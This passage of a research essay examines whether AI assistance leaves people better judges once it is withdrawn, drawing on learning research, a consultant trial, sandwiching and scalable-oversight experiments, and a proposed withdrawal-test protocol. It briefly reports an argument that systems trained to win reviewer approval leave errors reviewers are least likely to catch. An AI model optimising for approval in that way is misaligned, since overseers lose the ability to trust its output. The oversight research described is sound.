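# Measuring whether AI assistance leaves humans better judges once it is withdrawn

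## What does it mean for AI assistance to leave someone a better judge?

People use AI assistants to help them judge whether something is true, correct or sound, such as a health claim, a news story, a student's essay, a piece of code or the output of another AI system. Their judgements are often more accurate while they have the assistant. After a month of this, their unassisted judgement may have improved, worsened or stayed about the same, and their scores from that month cannot show which. Researchers in education, psychology, misinformation and AI safety have all encountered this problem but use different names for it, so the terms need some care.

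### One claim about a sports drink

A man who doesn't exercise regularly reads that a sports drink improves performance in people like him, and asks a chatbot whether this is true. The only evidence is a trial in which trained athletes performed better with the drink. Trattner (2026), who presents this case in *Verification Learning Theory*, says the right response is to withhold judgement, because the trial doesn't show whether the drink helps people who don't train.

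The man is the *judge* (some studies say evaluator or rater), the person who decides whether a claim, an answer or a piece of work is correct. Researchers score his decision against the *ground truth*, a reference answer that can come from experts, documents or a mechanical check. Suppose he judges twenty such claims with the chatbot open and gets seventeen right. His *assisted accuracy* is 85%. A month later he judges twenty new claims without AI and gets twelve right, so his *unaided accuracy* is 60%.

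The drop from 85 to 60 alone doesn't show whether the chatbot made him a worse judge. If he would have scored 50% before he first used it, he has improved. But if a friend spent the same month checking the same claims by hand and now scores 75%, then he improved less with the chatbot than he would have without it. Calling him a "better judge" requires a comparison, either with how he judged before or with how he would judge now had he spent the time some other way. It also requires *discernment*, the ability to separate true claims from false ones. If he came away doubting everything, he would catch more false claims but also reject more true ones, which would not make him a better judge.

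He could come away from the sports-drink question remembering the verdict on the drink, or he could learn the rule behind it, that a finding may not hold for people unlike those studied. With the rule, he could also judge claims on other topics. If he were told that a reading app helps adults who are learning a second language, based on one trial in children, he would know to withhold judgment. *Transfer* is using something learned on practised items to judge new ones.

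He could also have scored well without learning anything. If the chatbot replies that the evidence is insufficient, he can copy that down without looking at the trial. This is *deference*, adopting the assistant's verdict without checking it, and assisted accuracy can reveal it only when the assistant is wrong. If he follows a wrong verdict on a claim he would have judged better alone, that is *overreliance*.

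Most studies of AI help with claims measure something other than transfer. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026), a proposed protocol for such studies, separates later skill from three outcomes that people easily mistake for it. The man may end up with a *corrected belief* about the drink, which is worth having but could last for years without helping him with the reading app. His *trust* in the chatbot may rise, but trust is an attitude to a tool, not an ability. The 85% is the *accuracy of the human-AI team*, which could rise because the company behind the chatbot installed a better model, even if the man's own skill stayed the same.

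That leaves *lasting skill on new items*, and Trattner sets three conditions for measuring it. The claims must be new, or the test may only measure memory of old verdicts. Some time must pass, or a short-lived effect of recent practice may look durable. The researcher must also state what the judge may still use, because judging with ordinary web search and judging with nothing are different abilities, though both count as unaided by AI.

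### Why help can raise scores and lower learning

Psychologists drew the underlying distinction, between performance and learning, long before chatbots existed. In *Learning Versus Performance*, a review of decades of experiments, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) define *performance* as what an observer can measure during or immediately after practice, and *learning* as the relatively permanent change in knowledge or behaviour that supports retention and transfer. Pan and Bjork (2020) define retention as keeping knowledge and skills across weeks, months and years.

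Performance can overstate or understate how much has been learned. In a 1930 experiment, rats wandered a maze for ten days without reward and seemed to be learning very little. Once food was placed at the end of the maze, their errors fell almost immediately to the level of rats that had found food there every day, which showed that they had already learned the maze during the unrewarded days.

The reverse case matters more for AI assistance. In a 1968 study, people practised tracking a target with a joystick, some while another person physically guided their movements. The guided group did better in training and on tests soon afterwards. Six weeks later the unguided group did better, and the guided group had retained no more than people who had only watched. Reading can show a similar pattern. Students who read a passage twice recalled more of it after five minutes than students who read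 it once and then tried to recall it. After two days, and again after a week, the students who had practised recall remembered more, although they had gone back over only the part of the passage they could remember, about 70%.

Soderstrom and Bjork favour the explanation that retrieving something from memory changes the memory and makes the next retrieval easier. Even attempts that are bound to fail can help. People who have to guess which word goes with "whale" before they see the answer, "mammal", remember the pair better than people who only read it. Help that supplies the answer removes the attempt from practice along with the errors. For the man with the chatbot, the attempt would be asking himself who took part in the trial. If he sees the verdict first, he can skip that question and still be right.

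Learners are bad at noticing any of this. In one survey in the review, 93% of students thought that cramming taught more than spacing study out, despite a century of evidence to the contrary. AI may add to the problem. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which people using tools like ChatGPT scored higher on logical reasoning tests than people working alone, but consistently overestimated how well they had done. So asking judges whether an assistant has improved their judgement is a poor substitute for testing them.

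Most of the experiments in the review concern movements, word lists and short texts, so it would be a stretch to predict from them how someone will judge health claims after a month with a chatbot. Some help does teach, and Trattner notes that novices learn well from worked examples. But the older research does establish that scores during assistance or straight after practice can be higher when people have learned less.

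Researchers studying AI in education have been slow to recognize this. In *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) single out a meta-analysis of 69 studies by Deng and colleagues, who set out to measure how ChatGPT and similar tools affect learning and reported a gain of about 0.7 standard deviations in academic performance. What that gain shows depends on whether the students still had ChatGPT when they took the tests. According to *The Wrong Test* (2026), an essay on measuring learning, the performance estimate drew on 51 of the studies. Nine of those let students use ChatGPT during the assessment, 33 did not report whether they did, and only nine clearly prohibited it. Weidlich, Gašević and Drachsler audited some of the same experiments and found that only a small minority combined a well-defined treatment, a suitable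 control group and an outcome clearly linked to durable learning. They conclude that the pooled figure could be too high or too low.

One study that Yan and colleagues cite comes closer to measuring judgement. Undergraduates gave better feedback on each other's work while they had AI-based assistance, but the improvement shrank when the researchers removed it.

### The consultants and the chatbot

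The same gap appears among professionals doing realistic work. *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports a spring 2024 trial that randomly assigned Boston Consulting Group consultants to two groups. One group received ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, and about twenty minutes of training in using it for technical problems. The other received equally long training in using Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and other public resources. Each consultant then attempted two of three 90-minute data-science tasks: cleaning and merging datasets in Python, answering questions about statistical models, and building a model to gauge how predictable football matches are. The designers, who worked with OpenAI, built the tasks so that ChatGPT alone would get them wrong. Forty-four of the firm's data scientists did the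 tasks without AI to set a benchmark.

The statistics task partly tested judgement. Participants read a plan, presented as ChatGPT's recommendation, for predicting whether a couple had taken out a mortgage. They had to decide, among other things, which measures suited the data and whether to change the order of the steps. The trial's *Online Appendix for Generative AI as a Temporary Exoskeleton* reproduces the task.

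The consultants who used ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than the control group on coding, 20 points higher on statistics and 17 points higher on prediction. Both groups then had to answer five technical questions without ChatGPT, on topics such as filtering rows in Python and the chance of three heads in three coin tosses. The researchers found no evidence that the ChatGPT group did better on these questions.

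Accounts of the trial give different sample sizes because they count people at different stages. Wiles and colleagues report in the earlier draft, *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, that they allocated 986 consultants, of whom 573 began and 487 completed both tasks. The main results are based on the 487, but the abstract of the later manuscript gives 573. The paper has since been published in *Nature Human Behaviour*.

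The null result shows less than the word "exoskeleton" suggests. The test had only five questions, so it could have missed a modest gain. The control group had spent the same hours on the same kinds of problem, so both groups may have learned something, in equal measure. The test also came right after the tasks and measured knowledge of data science, whereas a test of judgement would have asked people to evaluate new pieces of work. The data support the later abstract's claim that there is no evidence of a difference, but not the earlier abstract's claim that "little to no knowledge is retained".

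One further result does concern judgement. A few hours of working with GPT-4 made consultants worse at judging what it could do. Before and after the tasks, consultants in every group estimated how likely GPT-4 was to solve various problems. The groups' estimates started level, but afterwards the people who had worked with GPT-4 rated its chances 5 to 10 points higher than the control group did on each of the four problems that were beyond it.

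Learning does not always suffer when an assistant helps. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture or gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use AI. All then took a test without it. The students with AI access scored 7.2 points higher than the control group's 56.3%, and a week later, again unaided, they were still 3.9 points ahead of the control group's 50.0%. Most of those who used AI had worked alongside it, typically asking it to explain concepts. The few who had it do the work handed in better essays on the day but showed no such advantage a week later. Students chose how to use the tool, however, so this comparison is only suggestive. The questions covered the topic the students had just studied, so the result concerns retention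 and leaves open whether they would judge claims on a new topic any better.

### When the judge is checking an AI

Human judgement also matters for AI safety research on *scalable oversight*, which studies how people can supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Developers train systems partly on people's ratings of their output, and people make the final decision about whether a system is safe enough to use. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe tasks that lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a set of safety experiments implies about a future system. They argue that if developers train a system to win approval on such tasks, the remaining mistakes will be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

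An obvious remedy is to give the reviewers AI help. Researchers test this with *sandwiching* experiments, in which non-experts use a model that knows more than they do, and experts who know more than both check the result. The aim is a good verdict reached with AI help, and the reviewer doesn't need to learn anything in the process. This raises the question of why unaided accuracy should matter at all.

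### If the assistant is always there

There is a good case against caring about unaided skill. We don't judge accountants by how well they do long division, for example. If the assistant will be available every working day, patients, readers and customers will get the accuracy that people achieve with it, and a score without it measures performance in a situation that will not arise. Trattner, whose protocol measures unaided skill, grants that handing mental work to outside resources saves time and effort and is often useful.

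Trattner reports an experiment by Shaw and Nave in which people gained roughly 25 percentage points of accuracy from correct AI advice and lost roughly 15 from incorrect advice. Taking those figures at face value, an assistant that is right on a share *p* of items changes average accuracy by 25*p* − 15(1 − *p*), or 40*p* − 15, percentage points. The change is positive when *p* exceeds 37.5%, and at 90% it is 21 points. An employer who withheld such an assistant to keep staff in practice would be accepting many more errors now for a later benefit that might not occur.

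However, the argument assumes that someone else has already established how good the assistant is, and often that is the judge's job. If the chatbot's maker asks the man to rate its health answers and he consults the chatbot to do so, his ratings depend partly on how the chatbot rates its own answers. A high rating could then mean that the answers are good, or only that the chatbot is consistent.

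He could use a different assistant, which helps to the extent that the two make different mistakes. Two checkers that each independently miss 10% of errors will together miss 1%, but if they miss the same errors, the figure stays at 10%. Bowkis and colleagues warn that shared weights, training processes and data may make the outputs of AI systems more correlated than human work would be. They argue this without measuring the overlap, and they note that human researchers share biases too. Still, a person whose mistakes differ from the machine's is worth including as a checker, provided the judgement is the person's own, since copying the machine's verdict would also copy its mistakes.

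Judging well also includes knowing when to overrule the assistant. MIT Horizon's *Learning and performance in the world of generative AI* notes that it often takes a fair amount of learning to tell whether an AI's output is good, poor or wrong. On this view, someone who cannot judge a claim alone has no grounds for rejecting the assistant's verdict on it, which would explain the 15-point loss from bad advice. The consultants' misplaced confidence in GPT-4 is consistent with this.

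But the reply is too strong as stated. A person can know that a chatbot is unreliable about last week's news without knowing that news, and can notice that a cited trial enrolled only athletes without being able to search the medical literature. Spotting a fault may take less skill than reaching the answer unaided. Overconfidence also did little visible harm in the consulting trial, where those who had overrated ChatGPT before the tasks gained only slightly less from it than the others. The judge needs enough independent ability to catch the errors this assistant makes, and how much that is will vary with the task.

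The objection therefore holds in a fair number of cases. Assisted accuracy is the right thing to measure when the assistant's accuracy has been tested against a ground truth that doesn't depend on the judge, the assistant will stay available, and mistakes either do little harm or soon come to light. Someone deciding whether to buy a sports drink is probably in that position. The objection fails when the human verdict is itself the check on the AI, because it is used to train the system, certifies its safety or is the last safeguard against harm. In those cases, one needs to know both what the assistant adds while it is present (the Tool-Removal Cost in Trattner's protocol) and how working with it has changed the person (the Epistemic Transfer Effect).

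## What do comparisons of assisted non-experts with experts show?

AI safety researchers have mostly measured how much an assistant helps while people are using it, mainly through sandwiching experiments, which compare assisted non-experts with experts. With a model's help, non-experts can get considerably closer to expert performance. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from people judging the model's answers, and the standard design doesn't test what they can do once the model is gone.

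### How the sandwich works

Cotra proposed the design in 2021, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an early trial of it, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. The non-experts in this design understand the task and want to do it well, but lack some knowledge or skill it requires. The model has most of that knowledge or skill but doesn't reliably apply it. The experts can do the task or check it themselves. The model's ability lies between that of the two human groups, which gives the design its name.

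Cotra's example is medical advice. A chatbot's training text includes much medical research, but also outdated studies and uninformed social media posts, and its answers may reflect any of these. A group of people with no medical training tries to get only sound advice from it. They might ask the same question in several ways and accept only the answers that stay consistent. They are not allowed to consult doctors or the medical literature. They keep adjusting their method until they are convinced it works, and this cycle is the *inner loop*.

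The doctors then review the chatbot's advice and compare it with what the same chatbot produces under their own careful supervision. If the non-experts fell short, the researchers change the method and run the inner loop again. This larger cycle, the *outer loop*, ends with an assessment of whether any method of that kind is good enough and, if none is, how often such methods fail and how much harm the failures would do.

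The experts have to stay out of the experiment until the end, when they check the result. If doctors helped earlier, the experiment would measure what doctors can do with a chatbot. Without the final check, the only evidence of success would be the non-experts' satisfaction, and laypeople can be satisfied with bad medical advice. The long-term aim is a method that works the first time, on tasks where no expert is available to catch the mistakes.

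### Ten people and a chatbot

Bowman and colleagues simplified the design for their trial. Participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced live experts. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which someone overseeing a model in practice would not.

The questions came from two multiple-choice collections. MMLU draws on practice tests for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY tests comprehension of short stories of about 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes per question, so they had to rely on the chatbot to find the relevant passages in the stories. The chatbot had 52 billion parameters and was far weaker than today's. Five people worked on each collection, answering 100 questions with the chatbot and then 100 different ones without it.

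One person in each group scored so high alone (84% on MMLU, 89% on QuALITY) that there was little room for the model to help. Bowman and colleagues excluded both, so the results come from four people per task.

| | MMLU | QuALITY, five-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
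| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, votes pooled by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (estimates from earlier work) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than people alone or the model alone. They closed 55% of the gap between unaided people and the expert estimate on MMLU, and 63% on QuALITY. The MMLU expert estimate is a conjecture about how a committee of specialists would score.

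Average confidence also rose, from 54% to 80% on MMLU. The pooled vote was right on only 81% of the MMLU questions where its confidence was the highest the scale allowed. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the method was not good enough for high-stakes use.

The participants' notes suggest that they really did check the chatbot's answers. Some asked it for particular facts before showing it the whole question, so that a wrong answer wouldn't sway them. Some reset the conversation and asked about each option separately to see whether the answers agreed. On QuALITY, they asked for a quotation and then looked for it in the story. People might carry these habits over to new questions, or even to a different source of information. But the scores don't show how much the improvement depended on them.

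### Answer if you know, copy if you don't

In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and proposed a simpler explanation for such scores. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the others. A person and a model can together outscore either one alone this way, without the person ever evaluating an argument.

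A rough calculation shows how much people could gain by copying the model only when they don't know the answer. Someone who knows the answers to 43% of four-option questions and guesses on the rest will score about 57%, which is what the MMLU participants scored alone. If this person instead copies a model that is right 57% of the time on the rest, the score rises to 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or about 75%, almost exactly what the participants achieved with the model. The calculation is generous because it assumes that people can tell which answers they know, and that the questions they can't answer are no harder than average for the model. Still, a gain of this size doesn't require careful checking of the model's answers.

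The length of the conversations also suggests that cross-examination did not produce most of the gain. If it had, one might expect longer conversations to have gone better. On MMLU questions, participants sent the chatbot an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. Each extra message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer, and accuracy was highest when participants sent no messages. The pattern was stronger in a replication with a better model, where the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

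That evidence is suggestive at best. Hard questions probably cause both long conversations and wrong answers, so the extra questioning may have helped even though it went with lower accuracy. Recchia and colleagues say only that the strategy may explain some of the gain. On QuALITY, they found no relation between conversation length and accuracy. Participants could hardly have known the answers in advance, since the stories were fiction and they had no time to read them, but they could search the text for any passage the chatbot mentioned. The QuALITY result is therefore better evidence of checking, though checking there only meant finding a sentence in the text.

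The next experiment used questions that people knew almost nothing about. It is Study 1 in *Confirmation bias* (2025), the longer version of the paper. Each of 192 online participants answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model, a version of GPT-3.5, answered exactly three of each person's four correctly when asked directly. Participants first gave the probability that each option was correct. They then questioned the model for as long as they liked, with advice on how to cross-examine it taken from the earlier participants' notes, and gave their probabilities again.

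Non-experts working alone answered 55% of questions correctly, barely better than guessing. After talking to the model, they answered 71% correctly. The model alone answered 75% correctly, a statistically significant difference, so the non-experts would have scored higher by always copying its first answer.

Participants correctly answered 72 (37.5%) of the 192 questions on which the model's first answer was wrong. Given their overall score, they must have been right on about 82% of the questions where that answer was right. Someone who always copied the model would have scored 0% on the first set and 100% on the second. Compared with always copying, participants gained about 9 points of overall accuracy on the questions the model got wrong and lost about 13 on those it got right.

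Someone who always copies the model's answer has the better score but is useless as a check, since they never catch an error. The participants did catch some errors. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations in which people ended up right although the model had first been wrong. In 20, the model simply gave the right answer this time. In 40, the participants drew out contradictions, pieced together the answer from what the model told them, or did both. The remaining 12 included slips in entering the answer and conversations that yielded nothing useful.

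Half the participants read two short arguments written by the model, one for each option, before asking questions. This was meant to stop them from settling on the model's preferred answer too early, and to some extent it did. Talking to the model multiplied the odds people gave its answer by about five on average in the group without the arguments, and by about three in the group with them. When the model was wrong, participants who had read the arguments were more accurate, although the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance. Overall, the group with the arguments scored 73% and the group without them scored 69%, but the planned test found no significant difference in how much the two groups improved.

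The group without the arguments gave probabilities closer to the truth on average. Recchia and colleagues suggest this was because that group mostly trusted a model that was right three-quarters of the time. A scoring rule that averages over all questions can give people better scores for trusting the model, even when the exercise is meant to find its mistakes.

Poor results are fairly common when people work with AI. Recchia and colleagues cite Vaccaro and others' review of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. They did worse on decision tasks but better on tasks that involved creating content. The reviewers found no overall disadvantage when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

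### Twenty minutes of research

Participants in Study 1 spent about seven minutes on each question and couldn't look anything up. In Study 2, 106 freelancers in the UK had more time and could use the web. Each worked through 48 questions over several weeks, for $17.50 a question. They gave an initial probability, read an answer written by GPT-4, gave a second probability, researched the question online for about 20 minutes without generative AI, and gave a final probability. The researchers told them that the AI's answers were correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". As in Study 1, 75% of the answers were correct.

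Half of them also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that might help them check its answer. This group scored 73% and the others 74%, which was not a significant difference. In the first wave of participants, those given lists did slightly worse. Subject experts later reviewed the lists for the items GPT-4 had got wrong and thought only 39% of the questions were likely to steer a non-expert towards the right answer.

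More troublingly, participants were surer of the AI's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. This also held in the second wave, where participants earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Confidence rose less when the AI was wrong than when it was right, so the research did some good. But participants' explanations suggest that many took a failure to find a contradiction as confirmation. One wrote about a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

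Some increase in confidence is reasonable when a search finds no error. Suppose 20 minutes of searching exposes 30% of the AI's wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. A judge who starts with 75% confidence in an answer and finds nothing wrong should move up to 81%, and this will happen on most of the wrong answers too. But confidence should drop to zero on the 30% of wrong answers that the search exposes, so average confidence across all the wrong answers should fall from 75% to about 57%. The freelancers' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead. Unless they had trusted the AI too little to begin with, they were giving their unsuccessful searches too much weight. This fits the researchers' diagnosis of *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

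Another ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answers. They averaged 73%, the same as the people who saw GPT-4's answer. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 assisted participants, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Scores in the assisted groups varied much less and clustered near the AI's own 75%, as one would expect if most people adopted its answers. Ten people outside the randomised trial are too few to establish that the AI's answers added nothing, but their results suggest that the answers added little.

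Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to simple kinds of help and two-option questions, and they note that the bias might be weaker among expert judges. The models were also old. But a better model might not make the judge's task easier, because its remaining errors could be harder to find and people would have more reason to trust it.

### The missing test

None of these experiments was designed to test whether the participants had become better judges. Like most of the fact-checking studies that Trattner surveys, they focused on what people achieve while the AI is available.

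Bowman and colleagues came close to measuring the effect of withdrawing assistance, though by accident. Their participants did the unaided questions last, so the 57.2% on MMLU is a score on new questions from people who had just answered 100 with a chatbot. The researchers point out that anything people learned from the assisted round would make the chatbot's contribution look smaller than it was. But if participants had grown used to the chatbot or become tired, its contribution would look larger. We can't tell which happened, because the researchers didn't test participants beforehand or have a comparison group answer the first 100 questions alone. Within the assisted round, average accuracy improved by only 0.7% between the first half and the second, even though people saw the right answer every time.

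Study 1 measured participants' unaided accuracy before they worked with the model, so that score can't reflect any effect of working with it. To test whether participants' methods carried over to new questions, the researchers showed GPT-3.5 one of a participant's conversations, told it to imitate that person's way of questioning, and gave it 72 new questions. No one's method raised the model's accuracy by the 10 points needed for a bonus. The best raised it from 75% to 84.9%, apparently because very long exchanges gave the model more chance to correct itself. The study has no data on whether the participant who used that method had become better at answering new questions unaided.

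Study 2 had nearly everything a withdrawal test needs, including weeks of practice, a large supply of questions and a few people who practised without AI. It lacked only a final batch of questions given to everyone without AI answers.

A hypothetical example shows how much the omission can hide. Suppose that a group of non-experts judges health claims correctly 55% of the time, a model 75%, the group with the model 78%, and experts 92%. One common way to express the benefit is the share of the gap to the experts that assistance closes:

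(assisted score − non-expert score) ÷ (expert score − non-expert score) = (78 − 55) ÷ (92 − 55) = 23 ÷ 37 ≈ 62%

The researchers then take the model away and give the group new claims, and it scores 56%. Putting 56 in place of 78 gives 1 ÷ 37, so about 3% of the gap remains closed. If a report gave only the assisted score, the group would appear to have moved most of the way towards expert performance, even though its unassisted score had barely changed.

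Even the 62% overstates the non-experts' own contribution. Copying the model on every claim would have taken them to 75% and closed 54% of the gap, so their own judgement added at most 3 points to what the model could do alone. The one-point gain that remained after the assistance was withdrawn may be due to chance, which typically shifts one person's score by about 5 points on a test of 100 claims. If the gain was real, it could still have come from practice at judging claims rather than from the model.

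Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, use the sandwich design to study how non-experts can tell a model what kind of website they want. In their main tests, an AI plays the non-expert and another AI grades the resulting plan against a list of requirements. With one model, a structured series of questions raised the share of requirements met from 36% to 55%. Simulating users helps researchers develop a method quickly, and the team also ran smaller checks with real people. But the task is to state a preference rather than judge a claim, and a simulated user can't show whether a person would learn anything.

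Researchers also cannot get the missing data from working reviewers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production.

### Who decides what the right answer is?

All these scores depend on an answer key, which is harder to write when experts disagree. Once a model is better than the experts, sandwiching no longer has a more capable group to provide the key.

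Disagreement is normal even among well-qualified people using a common standard. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three economists or social scientists with PhD-level training rated the output of 280 AI research runs without knowing which version of the system had produced it. Their average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.67, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If one of these experts marked a judge wrong, another could quite easily have marked the same judge right.

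Sometimes no single expert knows the answer, but each can rule something out. A heart specialist may be unable to name a patient's illness but still be sure that it isn't a heart condition. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) derives a way to estimate accuracy from such partial answers. In a simple case, each question has four options, and a specialist eliminates one of the three wrong ones at random. A judge with accuracy *A* will have chosen the eliminated option with probability (1 − *A*) ÷ 3. If that happens on 8% of questions, the judge's estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.08, or 76%. This estimate is less precise than one based on a full answer key, with a standard error of about 8 points instead of 4 on 100 questions.

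Another option is to hide a document from the judge. The time limit on QuALITY did roughly this, since anyone who reads the whole story can answer the questions. The answer key stays reliable however good the model is, because the judge lacks information rather than ability. For the same reason, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, caution that success on such tasks may not carry over to problems that are hard in themselves. Hidden documents are also awkward for a withdrawal test, because a judge who still can't read the document once the model is gone can do little but guess, and letting the judge read it changes the task.

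Researchers can avoid that difficulty by inserting a known mistake into sound work and seeing whether the judge finds it. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted something.

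Planting a flaw also helps where experts would struggle to rank two pieces of work. Two independently designed experiments can differ in many ways, and each can have its own merits. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) instead pairs a plan based on a published machine-learning experiment with a copy that contains one deliberate flaw, typically changing about 2% of the text. The original only has to be better than the flawed copy. The judge has to pick the sounder plan in each of 1,858 pairs. Opus 5, one of the strongest models tested, picked correctly in both orders of presentation on 77.9% of the pairs, where guessing would give 25%.

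Both studies tested AI systems, but people could judge the same material with an assistant and later without one. A withdrawal test needs a large supply of fresh items, and this material provides one. However, the answer keys are imperfect. Ebadian and colleagues estimate from a check by human reviewers that 86% of their pairs are valid. If a perfect judge had to guess on the other 14%, it would pick correctly in both orders about 90% of the time.

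False alarms are harder to score. Litvak did not measure them, and warns that nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) describes a set of 30 documents with five planted errors each. Any other reported problem counts as a false alarm, even if it is a real mistake that was already in the document. Under that rule, a judge who improved enough to notice unplanned mistakes would lose marks for reporting them. Measuring discernment requires knowing which parts of a document are sound, which a list of planted errors doesn't show.

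Researchers can score a judge's reasons when they already know where the error is. Recchia and colleagues observe that most oversight studies check only whether the judge reached the right verdict, even though a judge can reject a bad argument for a bad reason. Their collection pairs expert-checked solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban with flawed ones in which experts have marked the mistake. Someone who correctly rejects a claim about sports drinks because "sports drinks are a scam" would get credit for the verdict but not for the reason.

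For mathematics and some software, a computer can provide the answer key. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so its result holds even when no human could have found or followed the argument. Researchers can show people an ordinary written version of the proof, ask whether it is sound, and compare their answers with the checker's result. They need to interpret rejections carefully, because a theorem can be true even if a particular proof of it fails.

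Translation into formal language is the weak point, because a computer may correctly prove a statement that differs slightly from the intended one. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) examines two collections of English sentences paired with versions in formal logic, and reports errors in about 42% of the items checked. After the researchers corrected the answer keys, the measured accuracy of leading models rose by 11 to 23 points. So a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original. Most claims people ask chatbots about, including whether a trial on athletes applies to someone who never exercises, can't be translated into formal language at all.

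## How is a test after withdrawal built and scored?

Trattner's protocol, posted in August 2026 and since revised, proposes the test that the sandwiching experiments lacked. Trattner says that researchers still need to try it out and refine it, and his own first study along these lines left out one of the four groups he recommends. He wrote it for tools that help people judge online claims, but the choices it covers come up in any withdrawal test, and most of them affect what the final score means.

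### From the baseline to the delayed test

Participants first judge a balanced set of true and false claims without AI and rate their confidence in each judgement. The researchers then randomly assign them to one of four groups. In the *answer-first* group, the assistant gives a verdict and an explanation before the person judges the claim, so someone asking about the sports drink reads straight away that the evidence is insufficient. In the *evidence-first* group, the assistant first shows the sources, points out what is uncertain and asks questions, such as who took part in the trial, and it gives any verdict last. The *active-practice* group checks comparable claims with ordinary web search and no AI. The fourth group gets no additional practice and spends the time on something unrelated.

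The *removal probe* comes immediately afterwards. People in the two AI groups judge new claims, some with the assistant and some without, in a randomised or balanced order. The other two groups judge the same number of claims unaided, so that the AI groups aren't the only ones to get extra practice at judging alone.

One to two weeks later, everyone judges another set of new claims without AI. A further test at about four weeks can show whether any effect is fading. After the last test, the researchers give participants reliable corrections, since some may still believe false claims they saw during the study.

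The probe may change the result that follows it. Trattner first expected the extra unaided practice to narrow the differences between groups slightly, but in the revised version he says it could narrow, widen or reverse them. Tests can prolong an effect. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* describes an earlier experiment in which the benefit of a 15-minute game about misinformation wore off after two months, but lasted three months in people who took repeated tests in between. Researchers with enough participants can give the probe to a random half of them to see whether it changes the result.

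### Two differences

The protocol yields two main numbers. The *Epistemic Transfer Effect* (ETE) compares different groups of people on the delayed test:

ETE = average delayed score after practice with AI − average delayed score of the comparison group

The *Tool-Removal Cost* (TRC) compares the same people with and without the assistant during the probe:

TRC = average probe score with the assistant − average probe score without it

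The comparison behind the ETE adjusts for baseline scores, so a group gets no credit for starting out more skilled. Trattner attaches four labels to every ETE: the kind of AI help, the comparison group, how closely the test claims resemble the practised ones, and what the judges could still use during the test. Two studies may seem to contradict each other because their labels differ.

In Trattner's hypothetical example, people who practised with AI score 70% on the delayed test, the active-practice group also scores 70%, and the group with no additional practice scores 60%. The TRC is 20 points. The ETE is 70 − 60, or +10 points, compared with no practice, and 70 − 70, or zero, compared with active practice. Depending on the comparison group, a report could accurately say that working with the assistant improved people's judgement by ten points or that it taught them nothing beyond what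 ordinary checking would have.

If the AI group had scored 65%, its ETE would be +5 against no practice but −5 against active practice. The right comparison depends on what the assistant replaced. Someone who would otherwise never have checked a health claim is 5 points better off. A trainee fact-checker whose employer switched from manual checking to the assistant is 5 points worse off than if the employer had kept manual checking. The trainee may still be better than on the first day, so a negative ETE doesn't show that anyone's skill declined.

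The TRC of 20 points means that people currently judge much better with the assistant than without it. That isn't necessarily bad, because a tool can teach its users something and still contain knowledge they lack. Trattner thinks this may be a realistic goal for professional software. He uses the phrase *verification on loan* only when people do better while they have the assistant but keep no advantage over those who practised without it. The phrase would fit the example if the comparison group had active practice, but not if it had no practice. In the revised version, Trattner stresses that the label depends on the comparison group. He also separates equal delayed scores from lower ones, and leaves a case unresolved if the data are insufficient to distinguish them.

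Even the active-practice group is a disputable comparison, because checking claims by hand is slower than checking them with the assistant. Suppose a person can check 12 claims an hour by hand and 30 with the assistant. If both groups judge 30 claims, the active-practice group trains for two and a half times as long. If both practise for an hour, the AI group judges two and a half times as many claims. Matching hours seems fairer when the question is how an employer should use staff time, and matching claims when the question is how much people learn from each claim. A study should report whether it matched the groups on hours or on claims.

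The groups can also unintentionally receive different feedback. An assistant that is always right gives its users the correct answer for every claim, whereas people who search for themselves may never find out whether they were right. If the AI group then does better on the test, the cause may be the feedback, which an answer key could have provided.

### Which claims, and how much later?

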